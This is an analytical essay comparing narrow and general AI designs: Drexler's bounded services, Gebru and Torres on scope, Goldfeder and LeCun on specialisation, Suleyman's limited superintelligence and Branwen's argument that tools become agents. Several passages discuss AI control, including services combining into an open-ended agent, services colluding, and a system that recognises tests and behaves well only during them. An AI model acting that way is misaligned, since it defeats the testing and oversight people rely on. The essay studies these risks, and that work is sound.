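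Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows about the world, so he does not ask for narrow training. In his example, a translator that knows some physics will do better with a physics paper. His proposal allows developers to create a service by writing instructions for a general model, as they now often do. It is also compatible with Michaud and colleagues' finding that learning a narrow skill can require training on other tasks.

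### Whether services can add up to an agent

Drexler argues that a system of services differs from one agent pursuing one goal. Its operators can restrict the information and resources each service receives, and they can have services compete and check each other's work. He thinks operators can easily disrupt collusion between services. But he writes that these measures reduce the problem of control without solving it, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

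A short, trivial program can combine bounded services into a system that pursues an open-ended goal. For example, one service might make plans, another write code, a third send messages and a fourth make payments, each stopping when its task is done. The program could give the planner a goal, send each step of the plan to the right service, report the results back to the planner, and repeat until the goal is met. Each service would still be bounded, but the combination could keep pursuing the goal for as long as it ran.

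*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, considers a larger version of this problem, in which general intelligence might arise from many less capable agents working together, much as people form organisations that can do more than any single member. If one company built a generally intelligent system, it could test the system and add safeguards before release. With many agents, there might be no single developer who could test the whole system.

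About 10,000 agents worked together to find OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which shows how much a group can do. The proof is weak evidence about narrow services, because the agents all ran on the same general model and researchers directed them. The four-service example still shows that limiting each service does not guarantee that the combined system is limited. The safety of Drexler's proposal would depend heavily on how the services are connected: who can set a goal, how much the payment service may spend, and what makes the loop stop. Operators can impose the same controls on a general model.

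### Gebru and Torres on undefined scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres objected to general systems in a 2024 paper. Most of the paper, summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century eugenics. They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that if a developer presents a system as able to do anything, nobody can design tests to establish what people should and should not use it for. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

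Gebru expanded on this in an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the 2026 AI summit in India. She says no engineer designs a single vehicle to carry one passenger or a hundred, transport helicopters, and travel by land and sea. She wants small organisations to build tools for the people they know best, as Te Hiku Media does for the Māori language, Lesan for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. These organisations could share data and offer their tools through a common interface, so customers who need several languages would not have to deal with each organisation separately.

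Such organisations have trouble raising money. When Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, including 55 African ones, some investors told the smaller groups to close. Gebru's proposal is therefore partly about who controls AI, and a large company that built hundreds of narrow tools would only partly fulfil it.

Gebru's main example of a failure is Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech. Doctors use it for patients' notes, and it sometimes invents text. In one case, it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a sentence about a man with a knife who had killed people. Gebru blames the attempt to make one model do several things, and says that older speech recognition made mistakes but did not have this problem. However, she also describes speech recognition as a well-defined task. Having a well-defined task did not prevent the fault, though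 it does let testers count the invented sentences by comparing transcripts with recordings.

### Testing a general model in a fixed job

Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test everything a general model might do, because users can combine tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of solving an equation through Latin poetry. A thousand tasks can be combined into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and each combination could have many inputs.

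Nobody needs to test all of a general model's abilities if it does one fixed job, as with a hiring tool that can only invite or reject. Say a hospital wants a general model to send each referral letter to one of twelve departments. The input is always a letter and the output one of twelve names. Staff can test the system on 3,000 past letters, and if they find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below one in 1,000 for similar letters. A person can handle any letter the system is unsure about.

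This follows standard safety practice. According to *Safe AI* (2022), traditional safety engineering relies on predictable behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a responsible person who can take over. AI systems often lack these, but engineers can compensate by restricting what the AI is allowed to do. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) separates tests of a model from tests of the complete system, including its safeguards, tools and users. The hospital's system could pass the system tests even though the model inside it has no defined scope.

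A general model can meet Gebru and Torres's demand when its inputs, outputs and permissions all have firm limits. Narrow instructions alone are much less likely to be enough. A chatbot told to discuss only referrals can still accept and produce any text, and a user may get it to do something else. If it can also send emails or run code, its unused abilities become a risk. Gebru and Torres's argument therefore applies to many products that companies sell as specialised.

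A test on 3,000 letters reveals little about some dangers. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), want governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. One example would be a system that could recognise tests and behaved well only during them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers argue that developers cannot wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

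### Specialists that learn quickly

Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun (2026) are more concerned with performance than with safety in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to give up AGI as its goal, partly because they think even human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. People think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people.

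Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill. In their words, the AI that "folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

This goal is broader than the slogan suggests. The trained systems would be specialists, but the ability to produce them would cover everything people do and more. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own measure doesn't need a complete list, but someone still has to choose which new skills to time, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

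They also doubt that language models can reach this goal, because errors accumulate from one token to the next, as they do across the digits of a sum. A model that makes one error per 1,000 tokens would get through 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about once in 20,000 attempts. But this calculation assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to correct its own work, and general models have since written long proofs that checkers accepted.

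### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that search for the best value of a function by trying one option after another, as a program might look for the cheapest delivery route. They proved that any two such methods do equally well on average over all possible problems:

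Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two methods, m is the number of options tried, d is the list of values found, and each sum runs over every possible problem f. Walking uphill is therefore no better than walking downhill for finding a summit, provided that every conceivable landscape counts equally.

The same is true of learning from examples. Suppose a learner has studied some labelled cases and must label three new ones as 0 or 1. There are eight ways to label the three. If all eight are equally likely to be correct, any set of guesses will get 1.5 right on average, so a learner that uses the examples will do no better on average than one that ignores them and tosses a coin.

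Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no single algorithm can be best at everything, so a system does well by fitting its target problem. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over problems that hardly ever occur. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but for a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost always about as long as the list of results. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are therefore patternless, and no method can learn them. Real data is full of patterns, and different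 fields share some kinds of structure.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The network predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated and its design should have been a poor fit. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions. Language models have a similar preference. GPT-3 gave much lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even a GPT-2 model with random weights produced simple sequences more often than complex ones.

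A program could choose the method for each problem, so people would not have to do it by hand. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test examples.

This reply means that the theorem can't be used to argue for specialists. But it doesn't show that one trained network should do every job, because the experiments concern learning methods, and the same method can produce separate networks for proteins and English. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument in "negative transfer", which occurs when training on one task makes a network worse at another. But tasks can also help each other, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Learning English grammar helps with both legal letters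 and medical notes, so a model doesn't need entirely separate capacity for each.

Goldfeder and colleagues also count some general models as evidence for specialisation, because these models use only some of their parameters for each input. That makes their claim hard to refute. If a large general model beat every specialised model at protein folding, they could say that it had specialised internally, which would give little help to a developer deciding whether to build one system or twenty.

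### LeCun and Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's view of human intelligence in a December 2025 post that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He considers brains "extremely general" in this sense, and Elon Musk agreed with him.

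Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even ten yes-or-no facts can occur in 1,024 combinations, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ rules for answering yes or no to each combination. No brain could store more than a tiny fraction of these rules.

However, almost all of those rules are patternless lists, like the problems in the No Free Lunch theorem, and people rarely need them. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn without practical limits, and LeCun about what it can do within them, so both can be right. Neither position settles whether a company should train one model for a thousand useful jobs or a separate model for each.

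### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes the best-known historical argument for generality in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but later their progress levels off and someone else overtakes them with more computation.

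The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search and learning from self-play likewise succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on even less of that knowledge. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but neural networks replaced them. Sutton concludes that developers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

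Goldfeder and colleagues accept all of this, but they distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. They expect that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but they think such a system will still gain from working only on proteins.

Sutton's own examples fit their answer. The 1997 program played only chess, and a system that learns Go by playing against itself can do so without learning anything else. Both used general methods for a single purpose. AlphaFold 2, the main example in Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, fits less well, because its designers both focused it on proteins and built in knowledge of geometry.

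Later evidence goes beyond Sutton's essay because it includes successes in which the trained model was general as well as the method. General language models have overtaken specialised provers at olympiad mathematics, and GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the public financial tests used for both. Specialising in one field can still help, as it did for small models with many labelled examples, but developers can't assume that it will.

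### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants the most capable systems to have limits from the start. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes AI that works on particular problems, usually within one field, and has limited autonomy. He argues that a series of such systems would be easier to align and contain than one unlimited system that keeps improving itself. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control first even if that made its AI less capable than it could be.

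Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while he says doctors get about 20% right at most and order many more expensive tests. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates general-purpose language models, so it is better evidence for giving general models a specific job than for building a model that knows only medicine.

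Another of his examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, work, be creative and feel supported. That purpose is hard to call specific, because the companion would need almost all the abilities of a general chatbot.

Microsoft's plans were also broader than the proposal from the start. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Once the agreement changed, Microsoft set out to build leading models of its own. Suleyman's essay rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the move as an attempt to catch up in that race.

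In February 2026, Suleyman was still describing medicine as his team's main focus, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unofficial summary of a *Financial Times* interview. A May commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) contrasts his promise to restrict AI to particular fields with his forecast of human-level performance on "most, if not all professional tasks". Together with the plan to build leading models, these statements suggest that Microsoft wants general models as well as products for specific fields, a weaker commitment than Suleyman made in his essay.

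### Why tools might become agents

Limiting an AI's autonomy may be harder than limiting it to one field. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then evaluated charities, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route, shows it to the driver and does nothing more. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete such tools.

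One reason is economic. If a person has to approve each step, the person's speed limits the whole process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person's part of a process takes half the original time, an AI that does the rest 10 times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and one that does it 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop checking carefully once they trust the system, so keeping them involved does not guarantee safety.

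The other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to run a program or search the web. Similarly, a medical trial that adjusts to early results can reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to just answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

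Companies have moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and OpenAI's agents worked for days on a proof. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, adds that developers cannot keep a model tool-like just by wanting to, because training it for harder tasks tends to make it act more like an agent.

Branwen's argument has little bearing on whether an AI should be general, because an agent can be narrow, like a program that trades shares by itself, and a tool can be broad, like a chatbot that answers any question but takes no action. The argument is a serious problem for Suleyman's restrictions on autonomy, and for Drexler's hope that nobody will gain much from general agents. Suleyman partly concedes it, writing that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments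 would have to coordinate to prevent this. Branwen expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the move to agents, but not to remove the pressure for it.

### Better results or safer systems

The four proposals make different mixtures of claims about performance and safety.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Claim about performance | Claim about safety or accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Each service's task, time and resources | Services can do whatever a general agent could | Operators can separate, check and restrict services |
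| Gebru and Torres | The intended use | Local tools can serve people better | People can test a system only if it has a defined use |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | The tasks each trained system covers | Specialists outperform generalists | Not a main argument |
| Suleyman | The field and the degree of autonomy | Some loss of capability is acceptable | Limited systems are easier to control |

Comparing specialized and general models can test the claims about performance. If a general model does better, that would count against Goldfeder and colleagues' position but not Suleyman's, because he is willing to accept a weaker system. A specialized model that does better may still be dangerous. For example, a model trained only to write exploits would have a clear purpose and be easy to test, but it could do far more harm than a general chatbot.

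Accountability also depends on who promised what and whether anyone kept records, which performance scores do not measure. The EU can impose duties on the maker of a general model, and the maker of a narrow tool can try to avoid responsibility with a disclaimer. A city might reasonably choose a less accurate tool for its police because officers can check its answers and a court can establish who was at fault.

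Researchers can compare safety directly only by giving narrow and general systems the same job and counting harmful failures as well as correct answers. The NYU Langone study of clinical products did something close to this. Physicians rated the general models' answers higher than those of the specialised products, but the study found no significant difference in safety.
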